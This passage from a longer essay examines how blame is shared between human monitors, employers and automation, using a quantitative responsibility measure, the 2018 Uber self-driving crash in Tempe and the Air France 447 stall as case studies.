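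The comparison with drunk driving is also less damning than it seems, because nearly everyone knows what alcohol does to driving, whereas a new monitor may sincerely believe they can concentrate for a whole shift. Their employer is in a better position to know otherwise, as it can read the research and watch recordings of other monitors. It also chose the shift's length, how many people worked it and what other tasks they had. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should not conflict with a person's other duties, which rules out, for example, making someone watch the road and read a screen at the same moment.

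The prior-fault argument therefore applies to employers and designers at least as well as to operators. They too made earlier choices that led to the harm, usually with months to think about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, noting that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that those people may be responsible if the pilot ends up without control through no fault of their own. They also argue that designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check what a system will let them do. But a careless operator is still at fault even if the employer or designer was careless too.

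### The same lapse usually harms nobody

Suppose a system fails and needs human help once in every 10,000 hours, and 1,000 drivers each use it for 500 hours a year. It will fail about 50 times a year. If every driver is inattentive a tenth of the time, and failures are no more likely at those moments than at others, about five of those failures will happen while the driver is inattentive. All 1,000 drivers are equally inattentive, but only about five risk a crash that would lead anyone to examine their behavior.

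Philosophers call this moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in 1976. It seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot control, and the unlucky drivers did not control when the system would fail. But blaming all 1,000 drivers equally means either being very harsh with those who harmed nobody or treating one who killed someone as guilty of a minor lapse, and few people are comfortable with either. Ordinary careless driving raises the same problem, but reliable automation makes it worse, because the more rarely the system fails, the larger the share of lapses that go unnoticed.

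One way out is to separate fault from what a person has to answer for. The unlucky drivers were no more careless than the rest, but they may still owe the victims an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation. Baum and colleagues defend a related idea, strict moral answerability, for people who set the rules under which an AI agent will act. On their view, these people have to answer for harm even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If that opportunity is what matters, the idea seems to fit an employer or manufacturer better than a monitor, who had far fewer precautions to choose from.

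Moral luck also makes lapses harder for investigators to judge. They nearly always find a lapse when they examine a crash, and it looks exceptional because they have not examined the drives that ended safely. To tell whether the operator was unusually careless, they would need to know how often other people in the same job looked away. If most of them did so about as often, the lapse is better evidence about the job than about the operator.

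### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer's model replaces these judgements with a number. It covers causal responsibility, meaning how much the human contributed to what the combined system did, and the researchers intend it mainly for comparing designs before anyone builds them. In words, their measure is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the automation did, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

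Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the system's final action and *Y* is everything the automation contributed. *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The score runs from 0, where the automation fully determines the action, to 1, where the action is statistically independent of the automation.

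Suppose a machine recommends "stop" half the time and "go" half the time, and a human makes the final choice. If the human always follows the recommendation, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the action. No uncertainty remains, so the score is 0/1 = 0, meaning that by this measure the human contributed nothing despite making every final choice.

Now suppose the human departs from the recommendation at random in 10 per cent of cases. The two actions are still equally common, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But someone who knows the recommendation can now predict the action with only 90 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is

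−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the score is 0.47. The human gained nearly half of the causal responsibility by making random changes that were no better than the machine's choices and may well have been worse. The same calculation for other rates gives even stranger results:

| How often the human departs from the machine | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases, at random | 0.08 |
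| 10% of cases, at random | 0.47 |
| 50% of cases, at random | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The formula measures how well the machine's output predicts the action, which is related to control but not the same thing. A person who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, while one who does the opposite of every recommendation gets 0, even though every action would have been different without them. A company that used the score as a target could raise it by encouraging pointless overrides.

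Douer and Meyer avoid the worst of this in their own example, an imaginary weapon that classifies targets. They assume a rational human who has independent information and makes the best use of it, so the human has a reason for any departure from the machine's classification. In their calculations, the human's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, provided both weigh the possible errors alike. The calculated share is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

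That second result depends on leaving time out of the model, as they acknowledge, but time is most of the problem in a handover. The model gives the same score to a person with ten seconds to stop an action and a person with half a second, if they have the same information and make the same choices. It also assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, so it cannot represent an operator who gradually becomes complacent.

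People sometimes raise their responsibility score by making worse decisions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from an automated system. The model generally predicted both how much participants contributed and how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more causal responsibility than was best.

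### A zero score in a cheese factory

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. A sensor signals the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and signals that a full tank is empty. If the operator believes the signal, the detergent ruins the milk.

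An alarm is correct 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell whether a tank was empty in about nine cases out of ten, so even when an operator suspects that an alarm is false, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is correct. Checking the tank by hand takes 15 minutes and, if the alarm was correct, costs 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. For a suspicious operator, checking therefore has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and obeying about 11. The best policy is to obey every alarm, which gives the operator a score of 0.

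The researchers then told five employees a story about an operator who obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held that person fully or almost fully responsible. In a second story, the loss was smaller and the alarm more plausible, and three of those four assigned less responsibility. It is unclear which of the two changes persuaded them, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

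The supervisor had a reason that the model leaves out. In the first story, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours, so the operator could have called to ask. Calling about every alarm would hardly be worth the trouble, since the dairy gets roughly 144 such alarms a day and obeying one costs about 1.3 shekels on average. But the employees were judging what happened on one particular morning, and an average over all alarms cannot settle that.

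Douer and Meyer (2023) recognise this limit in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and add two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was by comparing its expected value, given what the person knew at the time, with that of the best available option, which always scores 1.

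In one worked example, an automated system reports a signal, and based on that report alone, the chance that the signal is real would be 72 per cent. The human's own observation is strong evidence against the signal, and combining it with the report lowers the chance to 8 per cent. The human rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real and a loss follows. By this measure, the human supplied 79 per cent of the information. The human also made the final decision, yet that decision receives the maximum score of 1 for reasonableness. A person can therefore make the larger contribution to a bad outcome without having done anything wrong.

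This comes closer to the question of blame than the original score does, but the number is less objective than it looks because it depends on the units of the payoffs. The formula raises the constant *e* to the power of the difference between the two expected values. In the example, accepting the report scores practically 0, but dividing all the payoffs by ten, as a change of currency might, would give the same choice a score of 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the person had time to combine the evidence. A driver with half a second does not, so after a handover, only information the driver could have taken in while there was still time to act should count.

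## Who was to blame for the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself using a system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, employed to monitor the car and intervene if its automation failed. Prosecutors charged only her over the death.

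The case is unusually useful for studying control because the car's computers and cameras recorded what the software detected, where Vasquez was looking and when she touched the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, combined these records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

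### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 45 mph, the speed limit on that road. Herzberg was crossing its path from the central reservation towards the right-hand side, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
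| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classes her as a vehicle again, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
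| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left, at 39 mph |
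| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors worked throughout, but the software had trouble predicting movement. It predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would probably follow its lane. Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classed them as a pedestrian, and it never classed Herzberg as one.

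Uber had also restricted what the car could do once it recognised the danger. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because false alarms from the unfinished software might make the car brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car applied it. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

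The limit on how fast the braking could build up was the tighter one. At that rate, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time between the recognition of the emergency and the impact. By a rough calculation, braking within both limits from the moment of recognition would have lowered the speed of impact from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. In theory, reaching that level instantly would have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her at low speed.

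### Did a handover take place?

Vasquez formally became the driver 0.02 seconds before the impact, when she turned the wheel and the system disengaged. At 39 mph, a car covers about 35 centimetres in that time.

The system never handed control to the operator in any useful sense. The one-second pause was meant partly to let the operator take control, but the system gave no signal when the pause began. The alert came only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, and it signalled that the car was slowing down. That is less than a third of the fastest group's average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Vasquez had looked up about 0.8 seconds before the alert, so it did not draw her attention to the road.

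The operator had responded normally to a real takeover request earlier in the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, then switched the automation back on.

Uber's procedures did not say that the car would ask the operator to take over in an emergency. She was supposed to watch the road and the system at all times, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB considered that Uber was aiming for Level 4, where the car needs no human to take over within its permitted area. While the system was still being tested, though, the operator's task was much closer to that of a Level 2 driver. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. The crash is therefore a much better example of what happens when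 a company relies on a human monitor as its main protection against a collision than of a person being surprised by a sudden handover.

Vasquez began to steer about a second after she looked up. That is roughly as fast as the manual drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator, who were already watching the road. She can hardly be at fault for that last second, so the case against her has to be that she was at fault earlier, in the five seconds before it and the half hour before that.

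### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

The time-budget formula, *T* ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*a*), gives a first answer. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s) with braking of 7 m/s², the braking term is

*v*/(2*a*) = 20.1/(2 × 7) ≈ 1.4 seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A driver who saw her then would have had 4.2 seconds to react before having to brake. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too little time to brake even with an instant reaction.

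Using the 5.6-second figure favours the prosecution, because at that point the car was coming to the end of a curve beneath an overpass, and drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the moment 3.9 seconds before impact. At that moment the car reached the straight section, about 74 metres from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just stepped into the lane next to the car's. Under the formula, this leaves 2.5 seconds to react.

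The NTSB gives a shorter time, 1.9 seconds from the same point, although it assumes harder braking. It apparently subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop. This is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. Overall, the NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

That estimate assumes that Herzberg was visible. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer of similar height, in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, at several points along her likely path. Another officer drove the same car towards the site and reported seeing the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test is weaker evidence than that distance suggests, because the driver was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the investigators also checked the lines of sight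 and found nothing that would have hidden Herzberg at any time after the radar detected her, when she was about 107 metres away. They also judged that the streetlights lit her path well enough.

In the car's video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the collision, shoes first. An operator who could see no better than the camera would have had about 0.6 seconds to react, too little to avoid the crash. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording. Judging the crash by the video alone would therefore be too lenient on both Vasquez and the car, whose radar and lidar do not depend on streetlights.

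The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The "probably" is justified, because a margin of 2.5 seconds is about twice what the manual drivers in Gold and colleagues' study needed but close to the average takeover time after a period of automation. An attentive operator might also have made the same mistake as the test-track drivers who saw the obstacle but left it to the car. Vasquez had been trained to expect failures, but she had completed this route 73 times with the automation on. On the other hand, the formula requires more than was necessary, because Herzberg was still walking and might have got across if the car had only slowed down in time.

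### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

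Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also rated the system to slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car travelling at 44 mph would still be going faster than 10 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model at the same speed, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

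Uber removed a protection that would quite possibly have saved Herzberg's life, and its own emergency design did not replace it. The conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's was real, but Uber's engineers took at most nine months to solve it. By December 2018, when Uber returned to public roads, they had moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

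Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. When Vasquez began her training, one operator watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat alongside with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, who made the notes on a tablet. Uber said that the tablet had made the task simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB objected that the change added to the operator's work, since using the tablet meant looking away from the road, and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder to spend a third of the drive looking at a phone. This may have mattered most in Tempe, because the second operator would often have been looking at the laptop.

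Uber could have found out how its operators behaved, because every car had a camera facing the driver's seat. But supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and Uber told investigators that it usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so the number caught is small, but it checked too rarely for anyone to know how many others did the same. There is no sign that anyone reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and in the last quarter of 2017 she received a reward for her performance.

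Those 18 cases do show that Uber knew operators were using phones at the wheel. It also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Uber had trained its operators to handle a hazard that it had not properly designed its software to handle, and then did little to check whether they were watching for it. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

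Arizona required very little of Uber. Under an order that the governor signed less than three weeks before the crash, a developer that tested cars with nobody inside had to confirm in writing that the cars met certain requirements, such as being able to stop safely on their own after a failure. A developer that kept a person in the car only had to follow the ordinary rules of the road. Uber always had an operator such as Vasquez on board, so it submitted no statement. The state had no procedure for checking whether such statements were true.

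### The probable cause

The NTSB named as the probable cause the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed the factors that contributed, in this order:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
3. Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
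4. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

It attributed the first three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her perception or judgement. She had also broken Arizona law by crossing where she did, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

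By regulation, the NTSB determines causes and does not assign fault, but a reader could easily take this ranking for a verdict on blame. The order matters because a headline has room for the probable cause but seldom for five contributing factors. The emphasis differs in the body of the report, where two of the 19 findings concern Vasquez's inattention and eleven concern Uber, although three of those eleven credit the company with later improvements.

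There is strong evidence that Vasquez was inattentive. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds.

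The NTSB describes this behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions suggest different causes. The timing supports deliberate distraction on this trip. Vasquez put the phone in place about 15 minutes before the drive and appeared to be using something in the console before the car reached a public road, so a long spell of dull monitoring had not yet worn down her attention. Complacency may still explain why she thought this was safe, after 73 trips without hitting anyone.

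In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, saw automation complacency both in Vasquez's use of the phone and in Uber's decision to drop the second operator when the tests were going well.

### What she was looking at, and what the courts decided

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging app. The streaming company's records show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the drive, and the NTSB took this to be what had distracted her.

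The records don't rule out the lawyers' version. A show was playing, but the camera recorded only the direction of her gaze, not the place where the phone lay, so she could have been listening to the show while reading messages on another device. If Uber expected its operators to keep up with messages while the car was moving, it gave them two duties that nobody can perform at once, and much of the blame for her distraction would shift to the company. But Uber's written policy prohibited using phones while driving, and looking at a screen for 26.5 seconds is equally dangerous whatever is on it.

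No jury considered who was to blame. In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *What's my role?*, 2024). In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability, which Ryan and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity to find out how civil liability applies to automated systems.

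The plea changed the charge from negligent homicide, which requires proof that the defendant's negligence caused a death, to endangerment, which requires only that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. It therefore left open whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, and how much Uber contributed to her death. It also partly follows the solution to moral luck that separates the risk a person took from the harm that followed. But luck still decided who ended up in court. Other operators had also used their phones at the wheel and, as far as is known, faced nothing worse than losing their jobs.

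### Wrongful, excess or escaped blame?

The Tempe crash does not support a claim that the operator was wrongly blamed. A competent operator with the same information could have watched the road and would probably have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact. The evidence on vigilance does not excuse an operator who looked at a phone for a third of the drive and had been on the road for less than 40 minutes.

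To judge whether others escaped blame, one needs to set their contributions beside hers, which is what Ryan and colleagues do. They build on the four senses of responsibility in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* and draw a diagram of who was supposed to do what before the crash, with arrows for tasks, warnings and lines of authority. They then mark where each task went wrong, using standard words such as "late" or "insufficient", and replace the arrows with the kind of responsibility that followed. A condensed version of their results looks like this:

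| What went wrong | Actor | Legal duty | Contributed causally | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the driver | Uber | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor analysis of risks | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Lack of safety culture | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
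| Crossing the road | Pedestrian | Broke the law | Yes | None |
| Lack of public oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | Yes | None |

The column on legal duties largely explains the result. Traffic law set out Vasquez's duties and specifically forbade her to watch a screen while driving. For Uber's decisions, Ryan and colleagues found only good engineering practice, which is not binding. So a prosecutor had a ready-made rule to apply to the operator but none to apply to the company. The column lists "none known" for Uber's legal duties, but a company that tests cars on public roads owes other people reasonable care under the ordinary law of negligence. A civil trial could have examined whether Uber had taken it.

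The diagram also shows how risk passed from one actor to another. Uber's weak risk analysis led to software that recognised the danger late, so the warning came late too, and the last chance to prevent the crash fell to the safety driver. Ryan and colleagues conclude that others' failures arguably increased the burden of risk on her. This is right about risk, but it does not by itself show that she deserved less blame, because her job was to watch the road whether or not a warning came. A better warning would have protected Herzberg from the driver's lapse, but the lapse would have been just as serious.

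Some of their moral judgements are open to question. They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture because it brought this about voluntarily. But they treat its poor risk analysis as only a causal contribution, because its staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. That may excuse an engineer, but it is a strange excuse for the company, since the discouragement came from inside it. They acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective and that they built the model knowing the outcome.

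Despite these doubts, the claim that Uber escaped blame is well supported legally. Four of the company's failures contributed to a death, and no court examined any of them. The claim is much weaker for public and official criticism, which hardly spared the technology here or at Three Mile Island. Uber stopped testing on all public roads for nine months, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state. Federal investigators then published a detailed account of what the company had done wrong.

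One of Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone is that the system performed as intended, and Tempe does fit that condition closely. Uber's system reported no faults during the trip. It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, held back the brakes and sounded a late alert, as it was designed to do. The fault was in the design itself, which one can see only by asking who chose that design.

Excess blame is the hardest of the three claims to judge here, because it depends on whom Vasquez is compared with. She was far more able than anyone else to prevent the harm in the final seconds, but Uber's managers were far more able than she was over the preceding months. After the crash, they put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor within seconds when the operator looks away, left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped holding back their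 own system's emergency braking. Most of these measures needed no new technology, so the managers could have taken them earlier. If blame is excessive when others with at least as much control did no better and were blamed less, the criminal proceedings support the claim, though her light sentence weakens it.

That comparison is still between a named woman and a company. The public documents do not identify the managers and engineers who made Uber's decisions, so Ryan and colleagues had to model Uber as a single actor. Their model therefore leaves out whoever decided that one operator was enough, or that nobody needed to review the recordings regularly.

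## Who was blamed when automation left aircraft to their crews?

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had a usable handover. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, and one of the two copilots in the cockpit immediately took the controls. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

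Searchers took two years to find the flight recorders on the ocean floor. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from their data. Like the NTSB, the BEA does not assign blame.

### How the plane stalled

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. On Flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the airspeed shown on one display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 within moments.

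A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers limit the angle of attack, so the plane can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection. The crew still had a stall warning, a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound.

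| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the stall warning soon sounds briefly, twice |
| 0:11 | The other copilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again and reads 223 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
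| 1:32 | The other copilot takes control; the first takes it back almost at once |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; the plane is stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12 | The copilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns |
| About 3:42 | Both copilots move their sticks at the same time |
| 4:23 | Impact |

The captain had left for his rest period eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 hours of flying experience, less than half his colleague's total. His inputs took the plane from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height, an airliner can climb so fast only by losing speed, and this plane was soon too slow to stay up.

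The stall warning then became misleading. The computers discarded readings from the angle-of-attack sensors whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors could cause false alarms without enough airflow. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

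The intermittent warning makes the crew look most like victims of the machine, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA considered that it was already too late to recover when the warning began to stop and start. Before that, it had sounded correctly for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

The design of the controls mattered earlier. Each A330 pilot has a side-stick by the outer armrest, and moving one stick does not move the other. At night and in cloud, the second copilot could not easily see that the copilot flying was pulling back. He noticed from the instruments that the plane was climbing, and told the copilot flying several times to descend. The copilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the plane kept climbing, and the second copilot went back to diagnosing the failure. With linked control columns, the second copilot would have felt the pull in his own hands.

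Elish describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled back, without either knowing. The BEA's history of the flight does not support this as an explanation of the crash, because it records simultaneous inputs only about 40 seconds before impact. The more important problem was that one pilot could not see what the other was doing in the first minute.

### Could a competent crew have saved the plane?

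The crew had less than four minutes to save the plane. It left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, and the correction needed grew with every further second. The BEA judged that after about two minutes, only "an extremely purposeful crew" that understood the situation well might have recovered. The pilots still had many times longer than a driver facing an obstacle, so slow reactions cannot explain the crash.

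The pilots also needed to do very little at first. In alternate law, the plane roughly holds its flight path when no one pushes or pulls the stick. The pilots had to keep the wings level, leave the nose about where it was and add some thrust, because the engines were producing slightly less than level flight required. Even after the stall began, the remedy was to lower the nose, which pilots learn in their first hours of training.

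The copilot's first reaction is fairly easy to understand. The alarm startled him, the plane was rolling, and his display wrongly showed a loss of more than 300 feet. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. Its possible explanations included that he was carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the failure, or that he was too absorbed in the roll to notice that he was raising the nose.

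Some of the instrument readings encouraged his nose-up inputs. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the display that show the pilot where to point the plane, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at the start of the long stall warning it indicated a slight nose-up input. He may also have thought that the plane was flying too fast, because his training had linked the shaking that precedes a stall to excessive speed as well, although in an A330 only an approaching stall causes it. If he had not registered the change to alternate law, he may have believed that the plane could not stall.

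The BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The Flight 447 crew's failure to apply the manoeuvre, or to believe the warning at first, is therefore weak evidence of incompetence. But the earlier flights stayed close to their flight paths, and their pilots, in much the same position, avoided the long pull on the stick that the Flight 447 crew made.

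Neither copilot had practised high-altitude flying by hand or without reliable airspeed. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew what to expect. Both had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the crash, but the simulator displayed no failure messages. On the night of the crash, failure messages filled the screen, but none indicated that the measured speeds disagreed, although the computers had detected the disagreement.

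It is hard to show that the pilots were wrongly blamed in the strict sense, because they made serious errors that other crews had not made, and they had enough time to correct them. The case that they took more than their share of the blame is stronger, because several organisations knew about the problems with the probes and had years to act. According to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace it, and mechanics modified the first plane on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had chosen not to require the change.

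According to the BEA, nobody hurried because a procedure for flying without airspeed already existed, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities thought the risk was under control. None of them noticed that crews were not using the procedure. This is much closer to Elish's idea than the misleading alarm is. The organisations had relied on the pilots as a safety barrier without checking whether that barrier worked, and when it failed, it looked like pilot error.

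### Six events and what the press made of them

The BEA's summary attributes the accident to a succession of six events:

1. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure.
4. The second copilot noticed the deviation late, and the first did not correct it enough.
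5. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or react immediately.
6. They never diagnosed the stall, and so did nothing that could have ended it.

Five of the six are things the crew did or failed to do. The report's conclusions repeat this list and add a second one that explains the events. It covers poor feedback from earlier incidents, the missing training, the lack of a clear message about airspeed, the flight director's misleading indications, and the crew's handling of their own surprise. The BEA adds that the accident "shows the limits of the current safety model", which assumes that a startled crew can first control the plane and then find the right procedure.

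Readers who stop at the first list will think the pilots crashed the plane, while those who read both will ask why trained pilots behaved this way. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), published the same day, had a neutral headline and began with the first list. Flying's *The Final Chapter* linked almost all the events to "crew training and expectations", which at least includes the role of the people who trained the crew.

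Elish's main example is a CNN story that described the pilots' "total loss of cognitive control" and did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the probe problem. That phrase comes from the BEA, and much of the passage she quotes follows the BEA's conclusions almost word for word, so the press selected from the official account more than it distorted it. As with Three Mile Island, she does not show how typical her example is.

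Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) still gave the short version of the BEA's findings, that the crew pushed their jet into a stall after mishandling a problem with iced-up sensors.

### What the rules expect of a pilot

The American regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it, so that nobody has to settle who decides while the plane is in trouble. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary.

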